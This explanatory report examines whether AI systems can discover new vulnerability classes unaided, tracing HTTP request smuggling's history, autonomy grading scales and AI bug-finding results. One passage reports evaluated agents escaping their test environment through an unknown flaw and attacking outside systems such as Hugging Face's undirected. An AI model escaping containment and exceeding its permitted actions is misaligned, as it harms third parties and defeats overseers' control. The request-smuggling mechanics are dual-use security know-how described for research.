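# Can AI find new classes of software vulnerability without a skilled human operator?

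## What is a bug class, and what would it mean to find a new one without an expert?

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do something the software's owner did not permit, such as reading another customer's data or running commands on a company's server. Programmers working on unrelated products make the same mistakes for the same reasons. Security researchers call each kind of recurring mistake a bug class and give it a name, such as SQL injection or buffer overflow. AI systems now find individual vulnerabilities without human guidance. It is less clear whether they can find a class that nobody has described, and how much of the credit would belong to the specialist who set up the system or interpreted its output. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as a class and what counts as help.

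A vendor can fix a single vulnerability with a patch, but when someone finds a new class, people have to go back through products they have already checked, because nobody was looking for that mistake the first time.

A CVE identifier is a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public list of known vulnerabilities in particular products. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the vendor has not yet fixed, often because the vendor does not know about it. An exploit is code or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A fuzzer is a program that feeds software many generated inputs to trigger faults. A language model is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text or code in response to instructions. An agent is a language model that plans its own steps and carries them out with tools. The harness is the software that gives the model tasks and tools and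 checks its output. The operator is the person who sets up, directs or interprets the search.

### From one flaw to a class

Suppose a photo-album program lets visitors open files in one folder, and a visitor writes a file name in an unusual way that lets them read the server's password file, which is stored elsewhere. That is an instance, meaning one vulnerability in one product. The maker blocks that spelling, but somebody finds another that still works. Researchers call this a variant, because it exploits the same mistake by a slightly different route. A general way of checking any program for this mistake is a technique, which is a reusable way to trigger, detect or exploit vulnerabilities of some class. The bug class here is path traversal, which covers all programs that build a file's location from a visitor's input and fail to keep the result inside the intended folder.

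The American non-profit MITRE maintains the closest thing to an official list of bug classes, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). A CWE number identifies a type of weakness, while a CVE number identifies one vulnerability in one product, according to OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*. In 2021 the list held 839 software weaknesses on four levels of abstraction, according to *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses* (2021). From broadest to narrowest, these are pillar, class, base and variant.

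MITRE assigns an entry's level by how many of five things its description specifies: a behaviour, a property, a technology, a language and a resource. Path traversal is a base-level entry, which MITRE's *CWE Glossary* breaks into a behaviour (control of a pathname), a resource (a directory) and a property (the directory is restricted). The glossary describes base entries as detailed enough to suggest specific methods of detection and prevention, which is roughly what security researchers usually mean by a bug class. The catalogue's "class" level is more abstract. Its "variant" is a narrow type of weakness tied to a particular technology, so the second spelling in the photo album is not a variant in MITRE's sense.

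These levels overlap, because an entry at the class level describes one or two of the five things and an entry at the base level describes two or three. A weakness with two could belong to either. In version 4.0 of the catalogue, MITRE raised 18 entries from base to class and lowered 24 from base to variant. The glossary also has a term, "loose composite", for an entry that the public takes for one weakness but that is really a list of several. Its example is the insecure temporary file, where the problem may be the file's permissions, a race between two programs, or something else.

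Individual flaws do not fit neatly into classes either. *An Investigation of Hardware Security Bug Characteristics in Open-Source Projects* (2024) describes a many-to-many relation between bugs and vulnerabilities, in which one vulnerability can result from several bugs and one bug can contribute to several vulnerabilities. The relation between bugs and CWE entries is also many-to-many.

Specialists divide bugs more finely than MITRE does. James Kettle is director of research at PortSwigger, a company that makes tools for testing web security, and his work is the main test of this report's question. Kettle (2026), in *Can AI do novel security research?*, lists four kinds of novelty within a single field: new triggers, new patterns, new classes and new ways of turning a flaw into a damaging attack. Each class in his sense is a subdivision of what MITRE files under one number. A claim that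 an AI system has found "a new class" could therefore be right by Kettle's definition and wrong by MITRE's.

Since no catalogue settles the matter, a claim to a new class needs tests of its own, and three seem to be enough.

The bugs in a class must share a cause. Ten ways of crashing a server form a class only if the same mistake explains all ten. The insecure temporary file does not meet this requirement.

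The cause must also appear in unrelated products. Two products that copied the same faulty library count as one piece of evidence. Kettle uses a version of this test for much smaller discoveries. If one new trigger works on several different web servers, he takes that as a strong sign of a significant research discovery rather than a one-off mistake by one programming team.

Finally, earlier work must not already describe the class. This is the hardest of the three conditions to establish, because no literature search can prove that no earlier description exists. It is also where an amateur is most likely to go wrong. When Kettle first asked language models for new ideas in his field, the best answers were still old, but obscure enough that a newcomer might have thought them new.

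### HTTP request smuggling, a class with several birthdays

HTTP is the protocol browsers and web servers use to exchange requests and responses. On most large websites, the browser connects only to a front-end server, perhaps a cache or a firewall, which forwards every user's requests, often over one shared connection, to the back-end server that processes them. In HTTP/1.1, requests are sent back to back on that connection. Each server must use the headers, the lines of information at the top of each request, to determine where one request ends and the next begins.

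Suppose a request gives its own length in two contradictory ways, and the front-end uses one figure while the back-end uses the other. The front-end forwards what it counts as a single request. The back-end stops reading sooner, so the remaining bytes stay on the connection. When the next visitor's request arrives, the back-end adds it to the end of those bytes.

```
Front-end:  [ attacker's request ............. ] [ visitor's request ]
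Back-end:   [ attacker's request ] [ leftovers + visitor's request   ]
```

The attacker has now written the opening of a stranger's request. On some websites, that is enough to steal the stranger's login or send them a page the attacker chose. This disagreement is called an HTTP desync, and the older name for attacks that use it is request smuggling.

Watchfire, a web security company, published the founding paper on 6 June 2005, and its director of security research, Ory Segal (2005), announced it to the Bugtraq mailing list the same day in *A new whitepaper by Watchfire*. Linhart, Klein and colleagues (2005), in *HTTP Request Smuggling*, began with two products from the same company, Sun. Given a request with two conflicting lengths, Sun's web server used the first and its proxy used the second. This mismatch let them make the proxy store one page under another page's address, so that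 every later visitor who requested that address got the wrong page. They showed the problem in more than two dozen pairings of products, with eight different proxies, caches and firewalls in front, and called the list partial.

These flaws share a cause and recur, but each one belongs to a pair of servers. Kettle later pointed out that a parsing quirk is harmless when both servers have it and a serious threat when only one does, so it can be hard to say which server is at fault.

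Whether a class is absent from earlier descriptions is harder to judge. Linhart and colleagues wrote that their attack relied on techniques similar to those in three earlier works: a 1999 text on slipping web requests past intrusion detectors, a 2002 paper on bypassing content filters, and Klein's own 2004 paper on splitting HTTP responses. They claimed that smuggling was new because, unlike response splitting, it needed no fault in the website's own application, only small differences in how two devices read an odd request. That is a fair claim to a new class, though the attack clearly built on earlier work.

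Little work followed for almost a decade, according to *HTTP Request Smuggling in 2020* by Klein (2020), one of the class's four inventors. Some vendors did react quickly. Henrik Nordstrom (2005), in *Re*, a message to the Squid proxy's mailing list, credited the paper by Linhart and colleagues with starting a round of hardening in Squid and thought the problem quite manageable. Linhart and colleagues were less optimistic. They saw only one complete solution, identical strict parsing in every HTTP device, and did not expect it soon. MITRE added the class to its catalogue in July 2006.

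Régis Leroy, a researcher who publishes as Regilero, returned to the subject in *HTTP smuggling in 2015 part one* (2015). The HTTP standard already contained warnings about smuggling, but Leroy had spent six months struggling with the state of several open-source servers. He usually had the most difficulty explaining the problem to people. He presented the work at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2016.

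Interest revived in August 2019 with Kettle's *HTTP Desync Attacks*. He explained the long silence by saying that a reputation for difficulty and collateral damage had kept people away while the web grew more susceptible. In his slides for a conference talk later that year (Kettle, 2019, *HTTP Desync Attacks*), he named "HTTP Request Smuggling" as the topic he was really scared of and quoted a warning that anyone tempted by it "will not earn bounties", the rewards that companies pay for reported flaws. He earned over $70,000 in bounties and compromised PayPal's login page.

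Sending two conflicting lengths rarely worked any more, because many servers now rejected such requests. Kettle instead used a conflict between two different methods of marking a request's length. The standard implicitly allowed both in one request, so few servers refused it. He also added a safer way to detect the flaw. The obvious check, sending an ambiguous request and seeing whether the next one gets a strange reply, is risky on a busy site because the next request probably belongs to a real customer. Kettle's check made a vulnerable back-end wait for data that never came, and he measured the delay. He put the check into a free tool, so other people could look for desyncs with little risk of disrupting real users.

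By the three tests, none of this was a new class. Kettle himself says he "repopularized" an old one. Yet the 2019 work, which consisted of a better technique and a better detector, seems to have done more than the original paper to make the class matter. If an AI system had produced the same results in 2018, a judge who applied the tests strictly would have found no new class and missed most of the value of those results.

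Klein dates the discovery of request smuggling to 2005, but Philippe Arteau (2021), a security researcher not involved in the original work, based his introduction to the subject on three main publications, from 2005, 2016 and 2019. MITRE has renamed its catalogue entry, *CWE-444*, four times, and in 2022 widened it to include smuggled responses as well as requests. The Web Application Security Consortium's catalogue gives request and response smuggling separate numbers. In version 4.0, MITRE also moved the parent entry, "Interpretation Conflict", and others to a different level of its catalogue.

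Smaller discoveries inside the class are equally hard to date. In 2020 Klein published five new variants. He noted that Kettle's tool already listed one of them, although he knew of no published attack that had succeeded with it. He also described odd behaviour in single devices for which he could find no partner device to complete the attack, and left these as challenges for researchers with other equipment. In 2025 Kettle published a pattern he calls 0.CL as an example of a novel desync class. The name means that the front-end treats the request's body as empty while the back-end uses the declared length. The 2005 paper describes such a case, with one particular proxy as the front-end, under the name "backward smuggling". Both work only if the back-end answers before the whole request has arrived. Kettle mentioned backward smuggling in 2019 but set it aside as rarely an option. Careful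 people could disagree about whether 0.CL was a new class in 2025 or an old curiosity that somebody finally made useful.

The term "new class" is still meaningful, but anyone who claims to have found one should specify which level of class they mean and which earlier work comes closest.

### Where an expert can come in

The same history shows that a discovery involves several separate jobs. An AI system might do some of them and leave others to a person, and human skill can enter at five points.

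1. Choosing the field. Somebody decides which software or protocol is worth the effort. Kettle's choice in 2019, to go where other researchers were afraid to, was arguably half the discovery. For his 2026 experiment with an AI system he chose desync again, because after four years of research on it he was best placed to judge whether a result was original.
2. Building the harness. Its designer decides what the model reads, what it may try, where it tries it, and which results count as a success. Kettle based his 2026 system on his own way of doing research, so some of his expertise was at work before the first run.
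3. Steering the run. A person watches the output and changes the instructions, the tools or the targets. Kettle, for instance, altered the part of his system that flags unusual responses after seeing what it had turned up.
4. Interpreting results. A strange reply from a server may be noise, a single flaw, or the first visible member of a class. Telling these apart takes knowledge of how servers work and of what others have already published.
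5. Proving them. An idea that works on paper may fail against every real installation. Kettle counts a desync idea as only "a research lead until it's proven on a live, third-party website".

The list matters because people tend to notice only the third point. A system that runs unattended for a week looks independent, regardless of what went into it beforehand or who sorts through its output afterwards.

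"Without a skilled human operator" can mean two things. The narrower meaning is that no expert takes part during the run. A specialist may choose the field and build the harness, but must then leave the system alone. Kettle calls this building the loop and stepping back. That leaves unclear where the run ends. If the system delivers a proven vulnerability and correctly explains why it recurs in other products, it has done the interpreting and proving itself. But if it delivers odd server replies and a specialist spots the class among them, the work still needs an expert, at the end instead of in the middle. Kettle's most important 2026 result, which he named Shared-Parser Confusion, raises this problem.

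The wider reading allows no expert at any point in the search. Somebody with no security training gives the system a goal and perhaps a budget, and the system picks the field, builds its own harness, recognises what it has found and proves it. Only experts who contribute to that particular search count. Language models have learned from the published work of security researchers, including Kettle's, so no system could qualify if that work counted as expert involvement. Human newcomers learn from the same papers, and nobody says that those researchers took part in the newcomers' discoveries.

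Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*. They write that existing methods of finding vulnerabilities depend on human expertise for domain knowledge and on human intervention throughout the process. A system that runs without intervention satisfies the narrower reading, but its harness may still contain that domain knowledge. *SoK* (2026), a survey of language models in vulnerability research, grades systems from A0 to A5 by the work that remains with the human. Only systems at the highest level choose their own targets.

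Somebody who knows nothing about HTTP could in principle start Kettle's open-source system and leave it to find a vulnerability. That would pass the narrower test, because no expert would be present, but fail the wider one, because the system would be searching one protocol along lines that Kettle, an expert, had written into the code.

Which reading holds also affects how quickly new classes could appear. If only the narrower one holds, AI multiplies the output of the few people who can build such a system for a field they know well. If the wider one holds, the pace depends more on the price of computing time.

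## What have AI systems found with nobody steering them?

By October 2025, AI agents working without human help had found vulnerabilities in real software, proved that they were real and repaired them, according to *SoK*, a November 2026 preprint by Amine Lbath and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the University of Grenoble and the University of Maryland. The preprint has not yet been peer reviewed. The evidence concerns individual vulnerabilities, and when the finders specify the type of flaw, it is nearly always one that already has a name.

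### What counts as unaided

Reports of AI discoveries are hard to compare because some systems flagged suspicious code for a person to check, while others delivered a finished repair. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers and found that researchers use "agent" for anything from one model with tools to a team of models that plan, act and criticise each other's work.

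Lbath and colleagues therefore split the work into four tasks: discovering a vulnerability, validating it (proving it is real), patching it and checking the patch. They rate each task separately from A0 to A5, using a scale modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the system does | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing | The whole task |
| A1 | Gives advice | Every action |
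| A2 | Carries out specific steps | Decides what the steps are |
| A3 | Plans and runs the whole task | Prepares each target, or helps when the agent gets stuck |
| A4 | Completes the task on a given target | Names the target |
| A5 | Works through many targets over long periods and recovers from its own failures | Nothing, not even choosing targets |

They also grade correctness, the share of a system's delivered results that hold up when a maintainer, a vendor or an independent reviewer checks them. At C0 most results fail, and the autonomy level does not count. At C1 most hold up. At C2 they hold up as often as an expert's, or about nine times in ten where nobody has published a rate for experts. At C3 they hold up as often as at C2, but on code that experts and fuzzers had already examined for years. The grades don't measure what a system missed, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities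 a real program contains.

AI also did much of the surveying. The survey drew on 53,057 papers, company reports, incident accounts and other sources. AI agents read the most relevant ones, proposed ratings and supplied a quotation for each. The resulting map has 128 dated steps, each marking when a system first reached a given level on one task, with separate records for internal laboratory systems, partner-only systems, public products and models that anyone can download. Two authors reviewed every step.

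In their first comparison with the agents, the two agreed on the autonomy level in only 10 of 16 cases. They then spelled out their scoring rules and had the agents rescore the whole map. This time the two agreed on the level of 107 of the 119 steps that were kept. In the final map, 85 steps rest on direct evidence from real software, and the others on benchmarks or inference. The scoring agents ran on Claude models from Anthropic, whose own claims are among those on the map. Outside firms have confirmed the most important of Anthropic's claims, which makes this less of a worry.

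According to the map, language models in early 2024 mostly carried out single steps in procedures that people had designed, such as writing the small test programs a fuzzer needs. The first agents that could plan the whole task appeared later that year. XBOW, a commercial hacking agent, reached A4 around June 2025. Organisations on HackerOne, a platform that collects vulnerability reports, judged 72% of its 886 closed reports genuine, but XBOW's staff had reviewed the reports before sending them. Without that result, the date for A4 moves to August 2025, when an agent for Android apps reached 97% precision.

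By October 2025, Google's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. A year later, agents running on freely downloadable models could find and validate vulnerabilities at A4 as precisely as an expert.

Two of the scoring rules matter for the question of new classes. The first is that a system's level does not drop when a person checks its results afterwards, because that check is used to measure correctness. This makes sense for single vulnerabilities, since an engineer who confirms that a program crashes has added nothing to the discovery. But under the same rule, an agent could score A4 even if a specialist had to spot the new class among its results.

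The other rule concerns expertise built into the harness. A system rates only A2 if a person dictates its steps, but the designer's knowledge doesn't otherwise affect the rating. A4 therefore fits the narrower meaning of "without a skilled human operator". A5 also requires the system to choose its targets, but a system could reach it even if the world's leading expert wrote the harness.

The scale also does not rate the discovery of new classes. It counts a discovery when a system reports a weakness that proves to be a real vulnerability, so an agent that found the first HTTP desync would score the same as one that found another buffer overflow.

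### Early finds, mostly in memory

A program sets aside a block of memory, called a buffer, for each piece of data it handles. Writing past the end of the block is a buffer overflow, and reading or writing before the start is a buffer underflow. An attacker who controls what the program writes there can sometimes take it over. Both classes of bug are decades old, and fuzzers are good at finding them because they often crash the program.

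In November 2024 Google announced that its agent Big Sleep had found a previously unknown vulnerability in SQLite, an open-source database engine. IT Brew's *Google’s ‘Big Sleep’ AI agent finds a zero day* (2024) identifies it as a buffer underflow. Google considered the discovery a first, although its team had set the agent up to look for memory errors. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, a vulnerability disclosure programme, was impressed by the demonstration but called the bug "relatively simple". He also pointed out that the agent had the full source code, which outsiders do not have for a product such as Windows. By Lbath and colleagues' count, Big Sleep had reported 87 vulnerabilities by October 2026, and maintainers had fixed 82 of them.

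Childs's objection about source code no longer holds. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) describes SLYP, an agent that examines commercial programs in their compiled form. SLYP found 39 zero-days in Windows, 31 in services that let programs call on one another and 8 in kernel drivers, the low-level code that controls hardware. At the time of writing, 23 had received CVE numbers, and Microsoft had awarded $203,000 in bounties.

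SLYP contains a good deal of human expertise. Its developers wrote about 19,900 lines of code for the agent and 8,700 for the tools it uses to explore and debug programs. In their tests, general-purpose agents came close to SLYP at finding flaws but struggled to prove them. With SLYP's tools, they became competitive at proving flaws too. In this field, at least, the specialists' contribution seems to have mattered more for proving flaws than for finding them.

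DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested unattended systems in its AI Cyber Challenge. Teams built systems that combined language models with conventional security tools. In the 2025 final, these systems searched real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted vulnerabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that one system found 77% of the planted flaws, though the figure may be the combined total for all the finalists. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted, which is better evidence of what they could do outside a contest. The planted flaws don't test whether AI can find new classes of vulnerability, because the organisers could plant only kinds they already knew.

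AISLE, a company whose AI system finds and repairs vulnerabilities, discovered twelve vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, the encryption library on which much of the internet depends. The discoveries became public in January 2026, and Schneier reported them in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*. "New" in that title means that nobody had reported these vulnerabilities before, not that they belonged to a new class.

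### Claude Mythos Preview

The largest body of evidence comes from Anthropic, which announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted it to selected partners. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes several weeks of searching for vulnerabilities, mainly in open-source software.

The researchers' harness was much simpler than SLYP. Each agent worked in a sealed environment with a program, its source code and no internet access. Its instructions were a short paragraph, essentially a request to find a vulnerability. The model had already ranked the program's files by how likely each was to contain an interesting bug, and the researchers assigned each agent a different file, starting with the most promising. An agent read the code, guessed at a flaw, ran the program to test the guess and wrote a report.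 Another agent then judged whether the flaw was real and important. At the end, professional human reviewers checked the serious reports before Anthropic sent them to maintainers.

The best-known result is a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver can tell the sender which pieces have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. Its code checked only one end of the range that the other computer claimed to have received. This mistake was usually harmless on its own, but a false range could overflow the arithmetic that OpenBSD used to compare positions and satisfy a condition that should have been impossible. The system then tried to write to a list entry that no longer existed, and crashed.

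Anthropic's agents found a way to crash OpenBSD machines remotely by combining a missing bounds check, an integer overflow and a null pointer. Programmers have known about all three classes of mistake for decades, but it takes some skill to see that these combine into an attack. Anthropic ran the agents on OpenBSD a thousand times for less than $20,000, which also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

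In FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video, the model found a 16-year-old flaw that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed. FFmpeg used one number to mark parts of the picture that had no owner, but a very unusual video could make that number refer to a real owner, which caused FFmpeg to write outside its buffer. Carlini and colleagues doubted that an attacker could do much with this flaw. A 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, a plain buffer overflow, was far more dangerous because it let a stranger on the internet take full control of a file server. The model found it and wrote a working exploit with no human input after the first request.

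Nearly all of this matches the narrower meaning of unaided discovery, but one anecdote comes close to the wider one. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model one evening to find a way to take over a program remotely, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. Carlini and colleagues do not say how many attempts failed, and the engineers worked for the model's developer, so this is weak evidence about what any newcomer could do.

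Carlini and colleagues chose to focus on memory errors for several reasons. Much critical software uses languages that allow these errors. Its maintainers have already fixed most of the easy ones, so those that remain are a good test. The team also had long experience with memory errors. Perhaps most important, a tool called Address Sanitizer detects them almost perfectly, so it could serve as a test oracle, the part of a search that decides whether an input has revealed a fault.

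The model also found many logic flaws, in which a program does something its specification or security rules forbid, such as letting someone past a login page. These flaws don't cause crashes, which had given the team a near-perfect check on the model's findings. Most of the published results therefore belong to familiar classes partly because of the team's choices and partly because of the model's abilities.

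Carlini and colleagues preferred zero-days to older benchmarks because a model cannot have memorised a vulnerability that nobody had reported. This is a sound reason to think the model did not memorise the particular bug, but it may still have learned about that class of bug in training. Textbooks describe integer overflows, for example, so a model can apply that knowledge to find one in an unexpected place.

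Outsiders could check little of this at first. Maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the findings, and Anthropic kept the details of the others secret. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some unpublished reports so that it could later prove it already had them. Professional reviewers examined 198 reports and gave 89% of them exactly the same severity rating as the model.

The evidence was stronger by May 2026, when independent firms had confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they had assessed, according to Lbath and colleagues. They graded the model A4 and C3, where C3 is their highest grade for correctness. This report discusses attempts to repeat the results with other models under the question of how to check such claims.

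Mozilla used an early version of Mythos Preview on its Firefox browser and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single release, according to a statement by Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, that Willison (2026) reproduced. The fixes are strong confirmation that the flaws were real. It is less clear that the model found them without human steering. *SoK* cites Mozilla's account of the work as evidence for A3, where people still prepare targets or help a stuck agent, and not for A4. Holley praised his team's part in the effort and did not claim that the flaws were of a new kind.

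### Flaws that do not crash a program

A website that lets one customer open another customer's invoices has a serious vulnerability but keeps running normally. Fuzzers are poor at finding such flaws because recognising them requires some idea of what the program is supposed to do. Language models have made it possible to find them automatically.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built NOVA, a system that reads source code. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) reports that NOVA examined 3,915 open-source projects in two months and produced 14,090 findings. Only 8% were in categories that fuzzers are good at finding. The others included broken access control, path traversal and code injection, all familiar classes.

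Only 85 of the findings matched a vulnerability in public records. Most of these became public two to eight weeks after NOVA found them, which Unit 42 takes as a sign that many organisations are now scanning the same software.

These numbers call for more caution than Anthropic's or Mozilla's because NOVA's own pipeline validated the findings, and as of August 2026 Unit 42 had neither named an affected project nor published a CVE number that would let others check them. Of the 5,421 problems NOVA reported with software packages that other programs depend on, 1,280 were flaws in the packages themselves. The other 4,141 were applications that could trigger a flaw in a package they used. Each application's owner needs to know about the danger, but these cases don't show that developers made the same mistake independently, because many applications can get the same flaw from one shared package.

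Bajaj and colleagues also used one iterative agent workflow on Windows drivers, the Linux kernel, Apple's XNU kernel, device firmware, and web applications, and found that it carried over without a redesign. This makes it more plausible that an agent could notice the same mistake in unrelated products, which is one requirement for finding a new class of vulnerability.

### Agents that chose their own targets

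In the cases described so far, people chose the software. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating exploited an unknown vulnerability to get out of their test environment. They then attacked several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had directed them to. Hugging Face and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, both confirmed that the agents found and exploited further unknown vulnerabilities in third-party systems over days to weeks.

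Lbath and colleagues rate this episode C1 and A5, the top level of autonomy. It is their only evidence for that level. Similar events have since involved models from Anthropic and Meta.

The intrusion is the most independent behaviour on record, and it is strong evidence that agents can select targets and exploit unreported flaws without an operator. On present evidence, it does not show whether they can find a new class of flaw. The survey describes the flaws as previously unknown but does not say what kinds they were, and any ordinary mistake is previously unknown until somebody reports it.

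### Has anyone claimed a new class?

Claims that an AI has found a new class of vulnerability are very rare, even from companies with a commercial reason to make them. Volz and Freedman, in *AI helps find major security bug in Java*, reported one of the most serious finds of the period. On 17 November 2026 Calif, a start-up whose researchers specialise in this work, announced that it had used OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber model to find a critical flaw in Java that could let an attacker into sensitive internal systems. Oracle released a patch the same day. Calif stressed the importance of this one flaw in software that banks, airlines and governments use, and did not present it as the first of a new class.

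The lack of reported new classes is some evidence, though not very strong, that unattended agents have not been finding them. A large search sorts its results into existing categories. Xu Zou of Palo Alto Networks spoke of the "closest category" in his team's taxonomy when he described NOVA's memory errors, and an unfamiliar flaw would presumably go into the closest category too. If five of NOVA's 14,090 findings shared a cause that nobody had described, the published totals would be the same. Someone would have to look through the findings for such a cause.

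On 29 April 2026 the security firm Theori disclosed Copy Fail, a vulnerability in the Linux kernel that lets an ordinary user become administrator. InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* (2026) credits the discovery to Theori's AI tool, Xint Code, but according to the finders' own account, published by Xint, the tool was following up a human researcher's idea. Linux keeps copies of recently used files in memory. The researcher, Taeyang Lee, noticed that these copies could end up in the part of the kernel that handles encryption, and suspected that the kernel's failure to track where they came from might be an "under-explored bug class". Xint Code then searched the whole encryption subsystem in about an hour, and Copy Fail was the most serious flaw it found.

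A week later another researcher, Hyunwoo Kim, disclosed Dirty Frag in a different part of the kernel. SANS Internet Storm Center places both flaws in one class, in which the kernel's encryption code overwrites the in-memory copy of a file that the user is allowed to read but not change. The second flaw supports Lee's suspicion, but the two do not quite make a new class, because both are in Linux rather than in unrelated products, and InfoQ assigns them to the same broad class as Dirty Pipe, a 2022 vulnerability. The idea of a class came from Lee, and the AI system searched for members of it much faster than a person could.

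Only Kettle makes the claim outright, calling Shared-Parser Confusion a "genuinely new class of vulnerability" in the executive summary of his 2026 research, published by PortSwigger. He says his system can do research with no human involved, but he credits this discovery to a version in which he put a researcher back in at one point, where each finding becomes the starting point for the next.

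## Why is a new class harder to automate than a new bug?

An automated search for vulnerabilities needs a way to generate ideas to try, such as odd network requests or guesses about a piece of code. It also needs a test oracle, which checks after each attempt whether anything has gone wrong. For new classes, the oracle is probably a bigger obstacle than coming up with original ideas, because a search reports only what its oracle can detect, and people don't build oracles for classes that haven't been described yet.

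### What a crash detector misses

A fuzzer's usual oracle is a memory-error detector, which tracks which memory each piece of data may occupy as the program runs and stops the program when an instruction reads or writes anywhere else. The fuzzer can then try millions of inputs overnight, unattended, and list the ones that triggered an error. This finds errors in places nobody suspected, but they are all memory errors or crashes.

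If someone had run such a fuzzer against a popular web server in 2004, a year before the founding paper on request smuggling, it would eventually have sent a request that gave its own length twice, with two different numbers. The server would have used one of them and replied as usual, and the fuzzer would have discarded the request because nothing crashed. Such a request is dangerous only when a second server uses the other number. Because the fuzzer was testing only one server, it could have produced examples of the new class thousands of times without anyone noticing.

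A language model, rather than a fixed rule, could judge each result. Anthropic did something like this when it had a second agent review the reports from its Mythos Preview searches, and a model can recognise many flaws that cause no crash. But models learn what a vulnerability looks like from what people have written, so they are likely to be most reliable on classes that already have names. They make mistakes even on those. Kettle found that the strongest models available to him mistook a server's ordinary HTTP responses to several back-to-back requests for a desync. He compares this to the errors of under-trained novices, and rewording the instructions did not fix it. Desync has twenty years of literature behind it, so these errors make it hard to trust a model's judgement of a class nobody has written about.

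### The arithmetic of false alarms

An oracle for unfamiliar faults has to be fairly loose, and loose oracles raise false alarms. An invented example shows how much this matters.

Suppose a system generates 30,000 candidates, of which 30 are real vulnerabilities, and the oracle flags all 30. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the others, that adds about 300 false reports. Someone then has to read about 330 reports, of which about 9% are real. If the oracle wrongly flags only 0.01% of the others, it adds about 3 false reports, and about 91% of the reports are real.

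For N candidates, R real vulnerabilities and a false-alarm rate f, with an oracle that misses nothing:

```
share of reports that are real = R / (R + f × (N − R))
```

The oracle's false-positive rate therefore has to be well below the proportion of candidates that are real, which is one in a thousand here. An oracle that wrongly flags one in a hundred harmless candidates is not nearly accurate enough.

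Suppose that one of the 30 real vulnerabilities belongs to an undescribed class. At an hour per report, a specialist would need about two months to read everything with the looser oracle and less than a week with the stricter one. Worse, the first example of a new class will probably look strange, and a specialist who has read 200 reports that were nearly all noise will be inclined to dismiss it.

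The easiest way to reduce false alarms is to accept only results that resemble a known attack, but this also rejects new classes of vulnerability. Kettle therefore calls the evaluation strategy the most important component of an autonomous research system. If it is too loose, notable discoveries are lost in the noise, and if it is too specific, the system finds only what its designer expected. He advises researchers who want to avoid competing with AI to choose a topic where automated evaluation is extremely difficult.

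Repeating the test is a better remedy when it works. If the 1% of false alarms come from random disturbances, such as a slow network, the system can test each candidate twice and report only those that fail both times. The false alarm rate then falls to 0.01% (1% of 1%), and the share of reports in the example that are real rises from 9% to 91%. But repeating the test doesn't remove false alarms that have a stable cause, such as a server that always gives an odd reply to a certain request for some harmless reason.

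### Old ideas, and the step from one case to many

Language models asked for new techniques tend to repeat ones that people have already published, as Kettle found when he tried this in his own field. He did not think that giving the same instruction 10,000 times would produce 10,000 new ideas. Adding background to the instructions can make the problem worse, because models focus too heavily on whatever they are given.

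Reusing an old idea does little harm in an ordinary search, because it can still uncover a new vulnerability in code that nobody has checked, as the Mythos Preview results show. In a search for new classes, though, an old idea is a failure even if it finds a vulnerability.

Finding a new class also requires someone to recognize that an odd result is an example of a general problem. The first case in the founding paper on request smuggling involved two Sun products that interpreted the same HTTP request differently. An engineer could reasonably have filed this as a bug in one product and fixed it correctly. Linhart and colleagues saw that any two HTTP devices might differ in the same way, and they tested other pairings to show it. An oracle that checks one result at a time cannot recognize a class, because the evidence for a class is spread over many results.

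### Testing for a broken guarantee

A good reply to the argument about oracles is that an oracle can check for something that must never happen without describing the fault that causes it, just as a shop can detect theft by counting its stock without knowing how the thief got in. For example, the oracle in Kettle's HTTP Terminator checks only whether one request changes the reply to another.

The best-known method of this kind is differential testing, in which a tool feeds the same input to two programs that are supposed to treat it the same way and reports any difference in what they do. Petsios, Tang and colleagues describe it in *NEZHA* as a way to find bugs that produce no crash or other explicit error, with each program serving as a check on the other. The tester doesn't need to know which program is right. In the 2004 example, a fuzzer that compared two servers could have flagged the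 request with two lengths as soon as the servers chose different ones.

Several research teams built tools like these before language-model agents were in use, and their results are the best available test of the reply.

### T-Reqs and HDiff: servers that disagree

*T-Reqs* (Jabiyev, Sprecher and colleagues, 2021) applied differential testing to request smuggling. Earlier attacks had mostly manipulated the two headers that determine a request's length. The team, from Northeastern University and the internet company Akamai, wanted to know whether other parts of a request could cause similar disagreements between servers. Akamai's Kaan Onarlioglu explained in The Daily Swig's *A new tool discovers novel HTTP request smuggling techniques* that the team supposed there must be many undiscovered ways to smuggle a request, because the HTTP specification is extremely complex and many server products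 have their own quirks.

The researchers gave T-Reqs a grammar, a set of rules for building valid HTTP requests. The tool builds a request from the grammar, alters it at random, sends the result to two servers and compares their responses. The researchers ran it on pairs drawn from ten popular products and, in Onarlioglu's words, found "a laundry list of brand new vulnerabilities". Several of the vendors later used the tool for their own testing.

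These were new vulnerabilities and new ways to trigger them, in a class known since 2005. The researchers had chosen the class, written the grammar and decided what to compare, so nobody had to recognise an unfamiliar class in the output.

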